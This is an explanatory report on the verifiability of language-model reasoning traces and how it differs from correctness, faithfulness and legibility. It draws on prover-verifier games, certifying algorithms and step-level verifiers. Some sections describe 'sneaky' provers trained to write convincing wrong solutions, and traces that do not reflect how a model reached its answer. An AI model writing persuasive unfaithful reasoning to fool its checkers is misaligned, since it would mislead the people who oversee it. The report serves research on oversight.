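# Verifiability of AI reasoning traces: whether a reader can check the steps, and how this differs from being right

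## What is a reasoning trace, and who reads it?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text of intermediate steps that a language model writes before or with its answer. Its verifiability is how reliably, and with how much effort, a given reader can tell from the text whether those steps are sound. This is separate from whether the answer is right. For example, a student may reach the correct result through algebra that no examiner can follow, while another sets out every line so clearly that the examiner finds a dropped minus sign in seconds. Language models produce both kinds of work, and a reader who cannot solve the problem alone may have only the trace to judge the answer by.

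A language model is a program that computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It produces both traces and answers this way. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the model can use results it has already written, which is why a trace can improve the answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a 2026 guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, contrasts writing a trace with answering in a single pass, where the model has no scratch work and cannot change its approach halfway.

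The guide includes a small example, finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The displayed reasoning names Euclid's algorithm and carries out three divisions: 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. The last nonzero remainder, 21, is the answer. Anyone with a pencil can check each line in a few seconds, but most traces are longer and messier.

### Steps and length

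A step is a unit of a trace that makes a claim or inference and that a reader can judge separately. Whoever studies the trace chooses where one step ends and the next begins. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, use a standard program to split the text into sentences. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, also start with sentences but split a sentence when its halves serve different purposes, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." The first half is a result, which is either correct or incorrect, while the second half is a plan, which cannot be false.

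Much of any long trace consists of such material. Lee and colleagues sort steps into eight types, including reasoning, planning, reflection on earlier steps, restatement and assumption. When they had a second model mark steps in mathematics and science traces for logical correctness, they gave it only the steps labelled as reasoning. A statement like "5% of the steps are wrong" therefore depends on how the researchers divided the text and which pieces they counted. Pairs of human annotators agreed closely on the types of steps (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement) and on the links between them (0.92). But one of the researchers had divided the traces into steps beforehand, so these figures don't measure whether two people would divide the same text in the same places.

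Models trained for long reasoning often stop partway through a trace, doubt what they have written and replace it. The traces that Lee and colleagues annotated contained an average of 19.1 checks made in the middle of the work and 6.1 checks of a finished solution. A reader who finds a false statement at step 40 therefore has to check whether the model withdrew it at step 43. Each step has on average only 1.3 to 2 links back to earlier steps, so the reader needs few premises to judge it but has to locate them.

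Reasoning traces vary widely in length. One sample in *Thinking Mode*, a guide to the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, is two sentences long: the user wants tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou, so the model must look up the date and then call a weather service. Lee and colleagues measured 1,260 traces and found a mean of close to 200 steps. QwQ-32B had the highest average, 455.6 steps, on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-32B, a model without special training in reasoning, had the lowest, 29.2 steps, on debating topics such as whether to prohibit flag burning. Roytburg and colleagues counted tokens instead and found averages from 686 for one of Google's small Gemma models to 5,716 for Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B.

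Those figures are averages for models that anyone can download. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and advises them to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting. If each step is a sentence of about twenty tokens, a 25,000-token trace would have more than a thousand steps. Just reading it once, without checking any steps, would take over an hour.

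### Outcome rewards

Developers train most current reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For mathematics, the procedure goes roughly as follows. The model writes many attempts, each with its own trace, at a problem whose answer the developers already know. A program compares the final answer of each attempt with the known one. Training then changes the model's internal numbers so that the sequences of tokens in successful attempts, including the traces, become more probable.

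A training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is right is an outcome reward. For an attempt with trace *t* and answer *a*, where *a\** is the known answer, the simplest version is

*r*(*t*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = *a\**, and 0 otherwise.

The trace *t* does not appear on the right-hand side, so the reward does not depend on the steps. If the model in the example above had written 462 = 3 × 147 + 12 on the second line but still ended with 21, it would have earned the full reward. It would have earned nothing if it had done all three divisions correctly and then miscopied the result.

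The usual name for this method is "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards". "Verifiable" here refers to the answer, which a program can check by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. It does not mean that anyone can verify the reasoning, or has tried to. Roytburg and colleagues describe the traces of models trained this way as optimised largely for one objective, the correctness of the final answer. Developers can add other terms to the reward, such as for format or length, and experiments are needed to determine how outcome rewards affect the readability of the steps.

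### Raw traces, summaries and later explanations

People use the word "reasoning" for several different texts, and a reader who checks one may learn little about another. The raw trace is the text the model generated on the way to its answer. A summary is a shorter version of the raw trace, usually written by a second model. A later explanation starts from the finished answer and argues for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used all three in an experiment with human readers, with raw traces from DeepSeek R1, summaries from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and later explanations from DeepSeek V3.

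The raw trace has one advantage over the other texts, which is that it was part of the model's input when the model produced the answer. Whether the trace reflects the process that led to the answer is the question of faithfulness. A summary lacks this advantage. Anthropic states that a different model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning and that the reasoning model never receives them. The summariser may therefore have introduced an error found in the summary, or hidden a gap in the raw trace by smoothing the text.

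Summaries can still contain checkable arguments. SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, the developer guide to the Grok models, prints one about a projectile that leaves a 45-metre cliff at 30 metres per second. By conservation of energy, the square of the final speed is 900 + 2 × 10 × 45 = 1800, so the speed is about 42.4 metres per second. A reader who knows school physics can check every line and so be confident of the answer, because a valid proof establishes its conclusion no matter who wrote it or when. But the reader can't tell whether the model reached the answer the same way, or how many wrong turns the summary leaves out. The same is true of a later explanation, and of the worked solution that a model often includes in its response. If the argument in any of these texts is invalid, that shows only that the argument as written fails.

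### What companies show

When Anthropic introduced extended thinking in 2025, it showed Claude's raw thought process, on the grounds that this makes the answers easier to understand and check. It no longer shows raw traces, and the other large American developers also withhold them. The table shows each company's policy according to its developer guides from the second half of 2026. Google's entry is based on its guide to the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and on *Gemini thinking*, also by Google.

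| Company and models | Readable text about the reasoning | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | None by default; a summary on request | Encrypted only |
| OpenAI, models up to GPT-6.2 Astra | None by default; a summary on request | Encrypted only |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 | None by default; a summary on request | Encrypted only |
| SpaceXSI, Grok 4.7 | A summary | Encrypted only |
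| DeepSeek, V4 | The chain of thought, in a field beside the answer | Readable |

Developers cannot read the encrypted copy, but they send it back with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all charge developers for the full trace, however much of it they display. OpenAI also reports the number of reasoning tokens in each response, so developers know how long the hidden text is. Developers cannot get around the restriction by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in its answer either. Anthropic warns that such a request may be refused on several recent Claude models.

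The companies cite competition and misuse, rather than any doubt about the text's value, as their reasons for restricting access to reasoning traces. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the encryption as a defence against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The company argues that a rival could copy Claude's abilities this way without copying its safeguards. OpenAI gives the same reason for deleting stored reasoning when a developer switches to a different model family.

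Users of the Claude app see an expandable section labelled "Thinking" above the response. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, it holds a summary, which sometimes breaks off because the company's safety systems have identified a risk of misuse. The same help page calls the section "valuable for verifying how Claude arrived at its conclusion". This overstates its value, because users can check only the summary. Few may try to do so anyway. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained about the loss of the detailed reasoning text. A reply on Google's behalf described the share of people who read the raw thoughts in the Gemini app as "very small".

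Because of this restriction, outside researchers can study complete traces only when a company returns them, as DeepSeek does, or publishes the model's weights, the files that let anyone run the model and see all its output. Roytburg and colleagues examined twelve open models and left out GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, because comparing real traces with summaries would have meant little. So much of the public evidence on checkable reasoning is about models other than the ones most people use.

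### The readers

The reader of a trace is whoever checks it, and different readers need different things from the text. A user mostly wants to know whether to rely on the answer. Users rely on their own knowledge and have little time, so they need a short argument they can follow.

A paid checker has more time and is told to look for mistakes, but doesn't always have more expertise. Palod and colleagues recruited 125 high-school graduates online and asked each of them to judge AI answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants received $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers chose people who knew enough to engage with the explanations but too little to solve the problems themselves. Such a checker needs steps small enough to test one at a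 time, because they can't compare the answer with their own solution.

Human checking is slow and expensive, so a weaker language model often does it instead. Roytburg and colleagues gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, the first part of a stronger model's trace and had them finish the problem. A weak model can read tens of thousands of traces, but it needs the trace to include the intermediate work. If a strong model skips three lines of algebra, a weak one may be unable to fill them in.

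Other studies use a model judge, which is a language model that scores a trace or looks for errors in it. The judge may be weaker or stronger than the model that wrote the trace. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether each reasoning step was correct, and showed it only the earlier steps linked to that one to keep the input short. Model judges can handle ordinary prose and almost any subject. Their verdicts can be wrong, so researchers usually compare a sample with human judgements before relying on the rest.

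A proof checker, such as the well-known Lean, is a conventional program that tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. It does not accept English, so a person or model must first translate the argument into the program's formal language and supply everything the prose left out. Even the three divisions in Anthropic's example do not explain why the last nonzero remainder is the greatest common divisor. A mathematician knows the reason, which is that each division gives a new pair of numbers with the same common divisors. A pupil would have to look it up. Lean rejects the argument unless this fact is supplied as a proved theorem, even though every number in the argument is correct.

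## How does verifiability differ from correctness, faithfulness and readability?

A shop sells pens only in packs of 12, at $9 a pack, and a customer wants 40. Three packs hold only 36 pens, so the customer needs four packs and pays $36. The table shows five replies a language model might give when asked for the cost.

| Trace | What the model writes | Answer | Can a reader check the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
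| Four packs | 40 ÷ 12 is about 3.33. The shop does not split packs, so the customer needs 4. 4 × $9 = $36. | Right | Yes, and they are valid |
| Three packs | 40 ÷ 12 is about 3.33, which rounds to 3 packs. 3 × $9 = $27. | Wrong | Yes, and the rounding is invalid |
| Bare $36 | The pens cost $36. | Right | No, there are none |
| Bare $27 | The pens cost $27. | Wrong | No, there are none |
| Sales tax | One pen costs $9 ÷ 12 = $0.75, so 40 pens cost $30. Sales tax of 20% adds $6, which makes $36. | Right | Yes, and two are invalid |

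The four-pack trace proves its answer. Each step follows from the problem, so anyone who can divide and multiply can accept $36 without trusting the model. A reader can also be sure that the three-pack argument fails, because the customer would be four pens short. Since the mistake is in one place, the reader can repair it by changing 3 to 4.

The two bare answers look equally plausible. To choose between them, the reader must solve the problem or rely on outside evidence, such as how often the model gets similar sums right. The pen problem is easy to solve, but for a problem beyond the reader's ability, the reader has only the outside evidence.

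The sales-tax trace reaches the right answer through two errors. It prices the pens singly, although the shop sells only packs, and it adds a 20% tax that isn't in the problem. A reader who notices either error should reject the argument but can't conclude that $36 is wrong. The errors cancel because four packs hold 48 pens, exactly 20% more than the customer wants. They also cancel for orders of 10, 20, 30 and 50 pens, but at 60 pens the method gives $54 instead of $45. Someone who compared only the answers for the five smaller orders would find nothing wrong, while a reader of the steps could catch the invented tax on the first order.

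Verifiability differs from step validity, even though readers check steps to find out whether they are valid. The three-pack trace has an invalid step but is highly verifiable, because almost any reader can tell quickly and reliably that the step is wrong. A valid step can also be hard to check. For example, a model could compress the four-pack trace into 9 × ⌈40/12⌉ = 36, where the brackets mean "round up to a whole number". This line is valid, but a customer who has never seen those brackets can't check it.

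The objection is stronger against definitions that require correctness. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a model checkable only if its solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them while rejecting wrong ones. A model that wrote only three-pack traces would fail that test, even if readers easily found its mistakes. But this standard applies to a model paired with a verifier. Someone reading a single trace still has to ask both whether its steps are valid and whether a reader can tell.

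### The same trace for different readers

The pens cost $36 no matter who is asking, but an engineer can check the line with the brackets and many customers can't. Psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos described this kind of dependence in group problem solving. They called a solution "demonstrable" under four conditions, which Fok and Weld (2023) summarise in *In Search of Verifiability*, a paper on when AI advice helps people make decisions. The group must share a system of words or mathematics, and that system must contain enough information for a solution. Members who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution. The member who solves it must have the ability, motivation and time to show the solution to the others.

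Most of these conditions concern the reader rather than the solution. The same text can therefore be verifiable to one reader but not to another, or to the same reader in an hour but not in a minute. Anyone who calls a trace verifiable has to specify the reader and the time available.

### A sound proof of an answer reached some other way

Suppose the model had seen an almost identical problem in its training data and reached $36 before writing anything. If it then wrote the four-pack trace, the trace would be unfaithful but would still prove that the pens cost $36. The sales-tax trace, by contrast, could be a faithful record of a bad method.

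According to Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a model may write detailed steps that an outsider can easily check but that have no causal link to its answer. Its answer may also depend strongly on steps too vague or incomplete for an outsider to check.

Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. They compare an unfaithful but checkable explanation to the justifications people often work out after reaching an answer by quick intuition. If the justification holds up, the decision maker has what they need. A faithful explanation may not help at all. For example, a list of every weight in a large linear model shows exactly what the model uses, but no reader could verify a prediction from it. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish between an account of how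 a model reasoned and text that lets a reader verify the solution, and they consider correctness more important than understanding when the stakes are high.

That ranking suits a reader who has one answer to accept or reject. But a shop that plans to let the model price every order needs to know whether the model counts packs or adds a tax, because the two methods give different prices for 60 pens. A clean proof written afterwards would hide which method the model used. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a model or predict how well it will generalise.

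Right answers are poor evidence of faithfulness. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured how much a model's steps and answer depended on earlier text beyond the steps that logically supported them, and treated this extra dependence as unfaithfulness. On mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts, the measure was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct.

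### Fluent text with a missing step

Researchers use "legibility" in two senses. Kirchner and colleagues mean reasoning that is "clear and easy to check", which is close to verifiability. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) mean only that a human can read and follow the text. This report uses the second sense from here on, so a legible trace may be confused or follow a wrong path from start to finish.

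A readable trace may also omit steps the reader needs to check the answer. For example, a model might write, "The shop sells pens in packs, so we should think about how many packs will cover the order. Taking the pack size and the price into account, the total comes to $36." The wording is clear, but the division and the rounding are missing, so the total is no easier to check than if the model had given only the answer.

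This text lacks coverage, meaning it leaves out some of the reasoning a reader needs to reach the answer. Emmons and colleagues score legibility and coverage separately, each from 0 to 4. To test the scoring, they took traces that had led to correct answers on difficult questions, damaged them and gave them to a model judge. When they encoded the text or rewrote it in an invented language, legibility fell to 2 or less. When they removed the most important step or random paragraphs, coverage fell, but the remaining text often stayed as legible as before. The damage was deliberate and often severe, so the test shows that a judge can tell the two properties apart, but not how often ordinary traces have one without the other.

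A trace can have full coverage and still be unverifiable. If a model guesses at random on a multiple-choice question and its trace includes this, Emmons and colleagues give the trace full marks for coverage, because it accurately reports that there was no reasoning. The reader still can't tell whether the guess is right. Emmons and colleagues would also give full marks to a trace in a language the user can't read, if an expert who translated it found every necessary step.

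To accept an answer based on its trace, a reader needs to see every step that matters, but one bad step is enough to reject the argument. If the three-pack trace stopped before the multiplication, the rounding error would be just as easy to see.

### Certificates

Programmers had to deal with unexplained answers long before language models existed. A conventional program takes an input *x* and returns an output *y*, and the user usually can't tell whether a bug has corrupted *y*. A certifying algorithm also returns a certificate *w*, easily checked evidence that *y* is correct for *x*. A separate program, the checker, takes *x*, *y* and *w* and accepts them only if *w* proves that *y* is correct. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) trace the idea to the medieval mathematician al-Khwarizmi, who described a partial check for multiplication. They know of more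 than a hundred certifying algorithms.

The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 shows what a certificate adds. A reader who doesn't know why Euclid's algorithm works must take its answer, 21, on trust. The certifying version in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) also returns two whole numbers, *s* and *t*, such that

21 = *s* × 1071 + *t* × 462.

Here *s* = −3 and *t* = 7, since −3213 + 3234 = 21. The reader checks that 21 divides both numbers: 1071 = 51 × 21 and 462 = 22 × 21. Any other common divisor of 1071 and 462 must also divide −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462, which is 21, so it can't be larger than 21. This proves that 21 is the greatest common divisor, and the reader can check the proof without knowing Euclid's algorithm.

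McConnell and colleagues require that a user can easily check whether a certificate is valid and easily see why a valid certificate shows that the output is correct. They therefore reject the complete record of a program's run as a certificate. A second machine could confirm that the program ran exactly as recorded, but the record supports the output only if the program is correct, which is what the user doubted. Such a record is perfectly faithful but doesn't let the user verify the answer.

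A good checker is usually much simpler than the program whose results it checks. In LEDA, a library of algorithms, the program that finds the largest possible set of pairs in a network has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. When a checker rejects a result, the output may be wrong, or the output may be correct and only the certificate faulty, as in the sales-tax trace.

Most reasoning traces offer weaker protection than certificates because they have no fixed format and no simple checker. But for some problems, a model could write something close to a certificate. For the pens problem, it would be two comparisons showing that 3 × 12 is less than 40 and 4 × 12 is not.

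### Surveyable and transferable proofs

Mathematicians began to argue about proofs that nobody could check when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published their proof of the four-colour theorem in 1977. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The proof has more than a thousand cases, which nobody could work through in practice without a computer. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument as the claim that traditional proofs convince, can be put into formal language and are surveyable. The four-colour proof is not surveyable, because no one could verify its calculations in a lifetime.

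Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes for checking it line by line. They recommend the philosopher Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, which means that a reader can check each step, and global surveyability, which means that a reader can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Reasoning traces need both. A reader who checked only the arithmetic of the three-pack trace would accept it, since 3.33 rounds to 3 and 3 × 9 is 27. The reader can find the error by asking whether three packs meet the order.

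The philosopher Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with its verification. A good mathematician's argument doesn't become a different kind of proof because one person can't follow it, and the same holds if a computer produced the argument and nobody can follow it. Teller's point supports separating validity from verifiability, because the steps of the four-colour proof were valid or invalid before anyone could check them all. McConnell and colleagues note that researchers later produced a formal proof of the theorem with a computer-assisted proof system. A program can therefore verify an argument that is too long for any human reader.

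A reader can confirm every step of a proof without learning why the theorem is true, so even a verified proof may leave mathematicians unsatisfied. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes this dissatisfaction with proofs that are convoluted or give no such insight.

Kenny Easwaran started from a puzzle raised by the philosopher Don Fallis. Mathematicians accept long proofs that probably contain mistakes, but reject probabilistic proofs that are almost certain to be right. One example is the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers, in which a program picks smaller numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. A prime always passes, while a number that isn't prime fails for at least three quarters of the possible picks. The probability that such a number passes *k* independent picks is therefore at most 1/4ᵏ, which is less than one in a billion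 for 15 picks.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, attributes the rejection to a lack of transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert can become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps. The written record of a Miller–Rabin test is not transferable. Its author might have selected 15 numbers that happen to pass, and the reader can't tell from the record whether the choice was random. A transferable proof may leave gaps if the relevant experts can see them and still be convinced. A set theorist, for instance, may need only a mention of a standard axiom where others want the details.

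Fallis replied in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that the benefits of transferability to the mathematical community don't explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs completely. Whatever mathematicians ought to accept, the distinction is useful for reasoning traces. A bare $36 from a model that gets 99% of such sums right resembles the primality test, because the reader has good evidence for the answer, but none of it is in the text. The four-pack trace is transferable, and a reader can learn from it even if the model is unreliable.

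### Advice that people can check

Fok and Weld apply a similar idea to people who make decisions with AI advice, arguing that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Contrary to many researchers' hopes, experiments often found that explanations did not help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and sometimes found that explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

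Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI says that a route to the exit exists. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the claim but not refute it, since a bad route doesn't prove that no good one exists. A single route is less helpful when the AI must choose which of three exits is nearest. In that case, they expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

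An explanation can be readable and faithful without letting the reader check the answer. For example, an AI might judge a film review to be positive and highlight the passages that most influenced it, such as praise for the special effects. The highlights are easy to read and may accurately show what the AI relied on. But if the review ends by calling the film terrible, the reader would have to read all of it to discover the mistake.

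To support the theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 combinations of study and task by whether the explanations allowed verification and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 cases, the explanations did not allow verification and the pair did no better. In five, the explanations allowed verification and the pair did better. In the other three, the pair did better without verifiable explanations, but so did pairs in which the person saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld were classifying published studies whose results they could already see. Many of the cases where the pair did no better also involved tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where no explanation could settle the answer in advance.

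Fok and Weld use "verification" to mean finding out whether the recommendation is correct, which takes more than finding out whether the steps are sound. In the sales-tax trace, a reader who spots the invented tax has correctly judged the steps unsound but still has to work out the price, so the trace has saved no time. Some readers will wrongly reject $36 because the argument for it is flawed.

An AI that is usually wrong is still useful if people can recognise its correct answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that assigns images to one of 1,000 categories and is right 10% of the time, and a person who is right 80% of the time alone. If the AI's explanations let the person recognise every correct recommendation, the person can accept those and classify the other images unaided. This raises the person's expected accuracy from 80% to 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82). The gain is small, and it depends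 on the person never mistaking a wrong recommendation for a right one.

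## How can verifiability be defined precisely?

Formal definitions of verifiability borrow from the theory of interactive proofs, which studies how a weak checker can safely accept answers from a powerful but untrusted source. The checker must be complete, meaning it accepts right answers from an honest source, and sound, meaning no source can make it accept a wrong answer.

Kirchner and colleagues adapted these properties to language models that solve mathematics problems. They call the model that writes solutions the prover and the model that reads them the verifier. For a problem *x*, the prover π writes a solution π(*x*), which contains both the reasoning and a final answer. The verifier gives any solution *z* a score *v*(*x*, *z*) from 0 to 1, its estimate of whether the answer is right. Let *c*(*x*, *z*) be 1 if the final answer in *z* is right and 0 if it is wrong. The prover is checkable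 by this verifier if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: for every problem *x*, *c*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover π′ in a class *H* and every problem *x*, if *c*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0.

Completeness means that the prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts each of its solutions. Soundness means that no prover in the class can write a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. Either condition is easy to meet alone, even with a verifier that doesn't read the solutions. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete when paired with a prover that is always right.

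The class *H* contains models from the same family as the prover. Kirchner and colleagues restrict it because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training. The verifier then only has to resist misleading arguments from the kind of model that supplies its answers, not every possible misleading argument. The guarantee no longer holds if a stronger model replaces the prover.

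No person or neural network meets either condition perfectly, so researchers measure how often each one holds. Kirchner and colleagues look for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's right solutions but few wrong solutions written to fool it. How many wrong solutions the verifier accepts depends on how hard the attackers try. A low rate means that the attacks so far have mostly failed, though a longer or cleverer attack might still succeed.

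Both conditions concern only the final answer. In the pens example, where 40 pens in packs of 12 cost $36, the sales-tax trace counts as correct because its two errors cancel, and a verifier that accepts it breaks neither condition. Even a bare "$36" can qualify, because a verifier that can work out the price itself will accept $36 and reject every other figure without using the text. The definition is therefore informative about the reasoning only when the verifier can't solve the problem alone, and Kirchner and colleagues assume that theirs can't.

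### The equilibrium theorem

Kirchner and colleagues connect the definition to a game that developers can use for training. The prover should write correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its sneaky role. A solution that fits the role always gets more reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, those the verifier scores higher get more. The verifier is penalized whenever its score differs from the truth. It chooses its strategy first, accounting for the prover's best response. If neither side can gain by changing its strategy under these rules, the game is in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

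According to the theorem, completeness and soundness hold exactly when the players are in such an equilibrium. One direction is simple to prove. If both conditions hold, the verifier has no loss to reduce, and the prover can't gain because its helpful solutions already get the top score and no wrong solution can score above zero.

For the other direction, suppose the game is in equilibrium. A verifier that scored every solution correctly would have no loss. Since the verifier moves first, it must also have no loss in equilibrium, so it accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover. If the helpful prover got a problem wrong, it could increase its reward by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier gave some wrong solution a positive score, the sneaky prover could increase its reward by switching to it. Each case contradicts the equilibrium, so both conditions must hold.

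The proof assumes that *H* contains every possible function from problems to solutions. *H* then includes a prover that answers every problem correctly and another that finds the most persuasive wrong argument for each, so the restriction to models of one kind no longer applies. The proof also requires a verifier that can separate right from wrong solutions without error, and a reader with that ability would have little use for a trace. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that real language models cover only some of these functions and choose their words partly at random, and that training may not find the equilibrium. The theorem shows that the game rewards the right behaviour, but the training experiments are needed to test whether real models learn it.

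### Taking correctness out of completeness

Kirchner and colleagues define completeness as a combination of solving a problem and convincing the verifier. Two models can each meet this condition on 60% of problems for different reasons. One solves only 60% of the problems but always convinces the verifier when it is right, so it needs to get better at mathematics. The other solves every problem but convinces the verifier only 60% of the time, so it needs to write more clearly.

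In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) call it unnatural to include correctness in the definition, since a model may get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs for others. Their version of completeness requires that, for every problem *x*, if *c*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1, then *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1. They also extend soundness to every possible solution, rather than only those from one class of provers. The first of the two models above can now meet the definition, while the second still fails.

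They prove a matching theorem for a game in which one model solves the problem and a second rewrites the solution for the verifier without changing the answer. They call keeping the answer unchanged "faithfulness", but the word has a different meaning here. At equilibrium, the rewritten solutions are complete and sound in the new sense, even if the solver gets some problems wrong.

Without correctness, however, a model that answered every pens question with a bare wrong price would count as checkable. Completeness applies only when the model is right, so a model that is always wrong satisfies it whatever it writes, and a verifier that rejects everything satisfies soundness. Kim and Lee also require only that some suitable verifier exists, and a verifier that knows all the answers suits every model. Without correctness, the definition describes a relation between a model's solutions and one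 particular reader, and interpreting it requires knowing who that reader is and how often the model is right.

### The first faulty step

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define a verifier that checks steps instead of answers. It takes a problem and the first few steps of a trace, and returns YES if the last of those steps is a legitimate inference from the problem and the earlier steps, and NO otherwise. To check a whole trace, the verifier is run on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. It accepts the trace if every result is YES, and otherwise returns the position of the first NO.

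A correct verifier accepts a sound trace, meaning one whose steps are all valid, and returns the first faulty step of any other. In the three-pack trace, 40 ÷ 12 ≈ 3.33 passes and rounding down to 3 packs fails. The verifier can ignore the last line, 3 × $9 = $27, because it follows from the mistake. In the sales-tax trace, the verifier returns the step where the model prices 40 pens at $30, even though the final answer is right. Whether the bare $36 passes depends on how much reasoning the standard lets a single step skip, which the definition leaves open.

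It also leaves open whether the trace answers the question. A model could correctly write that three packs hold 36 pens and stop without giving the price. Every step would pass, so coverage needs a separate check.

The definition assumes that a reader can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. This fits a textbook proof better than a trace in which the model corrects itself. A strict verifier would mark a line the model later withdrew as the first error, even if the remaining argument is valid. Some formats make the model list each step's premises so the reader doesn't have to search for them.

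Checks that look only at a step's arithmetic miss many failures. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a program that collects the equations in a model's solution and looks for false ones. Its AUROC was 0.741, meaning it gave a randomly chosen wrong trace a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was modest because 67.1% of the failed traces contained no false equation. The program flagged traces that followed a wrong plan less often than it flagged correct ones. A verifier that compares each step with the problem could catch some of these failures, but judging whether a step follows is harder than judging whether an equation is true.

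People also find it hard to judge steps in isolation. The research organisation Ought (2020) had experts write arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each step to participants who saw neither the review nor the rest of the argument. Other experts supplied quotations against each step. If the combined judgements marked any step as probably invalid, the whole argument failed. In the analysis of errors, 9 of the 25 false claims passed and 12 of the 24 true ones failed, even though the arguments averaged only 4.2 steps.

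In eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted, they had overlooked missing evidence. In one argument, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points showed that the reviewer discussed the politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the politics was the reason for the excitement. The judges missed this gap even though it was in a single step they had in front of them.

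### How many examples a verifier needs

A developer who wants to train a step-level verifier needs traces in which experts have marked the first faulty step. Balcan and colleagues calculate how many. Suppose there are *N* candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, and the developer picks any candidate that agrees with all the experts' labels. A bad candidate, one that errs on at least a share ε of traces, agrees with *m* randomly chosen labelled traces with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The chance that any bad candidate survives is therefore at most *N*(1 − ε)ᵐ. To keep it below δ, it is enough to have

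*m* = (ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With a million candidates, a 5% error rate and a 1% risk of failure, this comes to 369 traces. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 14. For infinite collections of candidates, a measure of their complexity called the VC dimension replaces ln *N*, and the number of traces needed grows with the logarithm of the maximum trace length, so long traces need only slightly more examples than short ones.

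This result covers only new traces that resemble the training examples. If a verifier rejects a model's seventh step, the model may rewrite that step until the verifier accepts it, and the rewritten traces may look nothing like the training examples. Balcan and colleagues therefore consider a stronger goal, a verifier that, on most problems, rejects every faulty trace, whatever its source. If each problem has only a few correct traces and the developer has all of them, the same formula gives the number of problems needed.

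If a problem has many correct traces and the developer sees only one of them, chosen at random, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to *N*. In the worst case, each candidate rejects a different block of traces, and only one block is faulty. When a block is missing from the examples, the developer can't tell whether it is faulty or just hasn't appeared yet. With a million candidates and 250,000 correct traces to learn from, any verifier that accepts at least half of the correct traces still has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting a faulty one. Some collections of candidates require far fewer examples. If each candidate permits a different subset of *n* axioms, there are 2ⁿ candidates, but the number of examples needed grows only with *n*.

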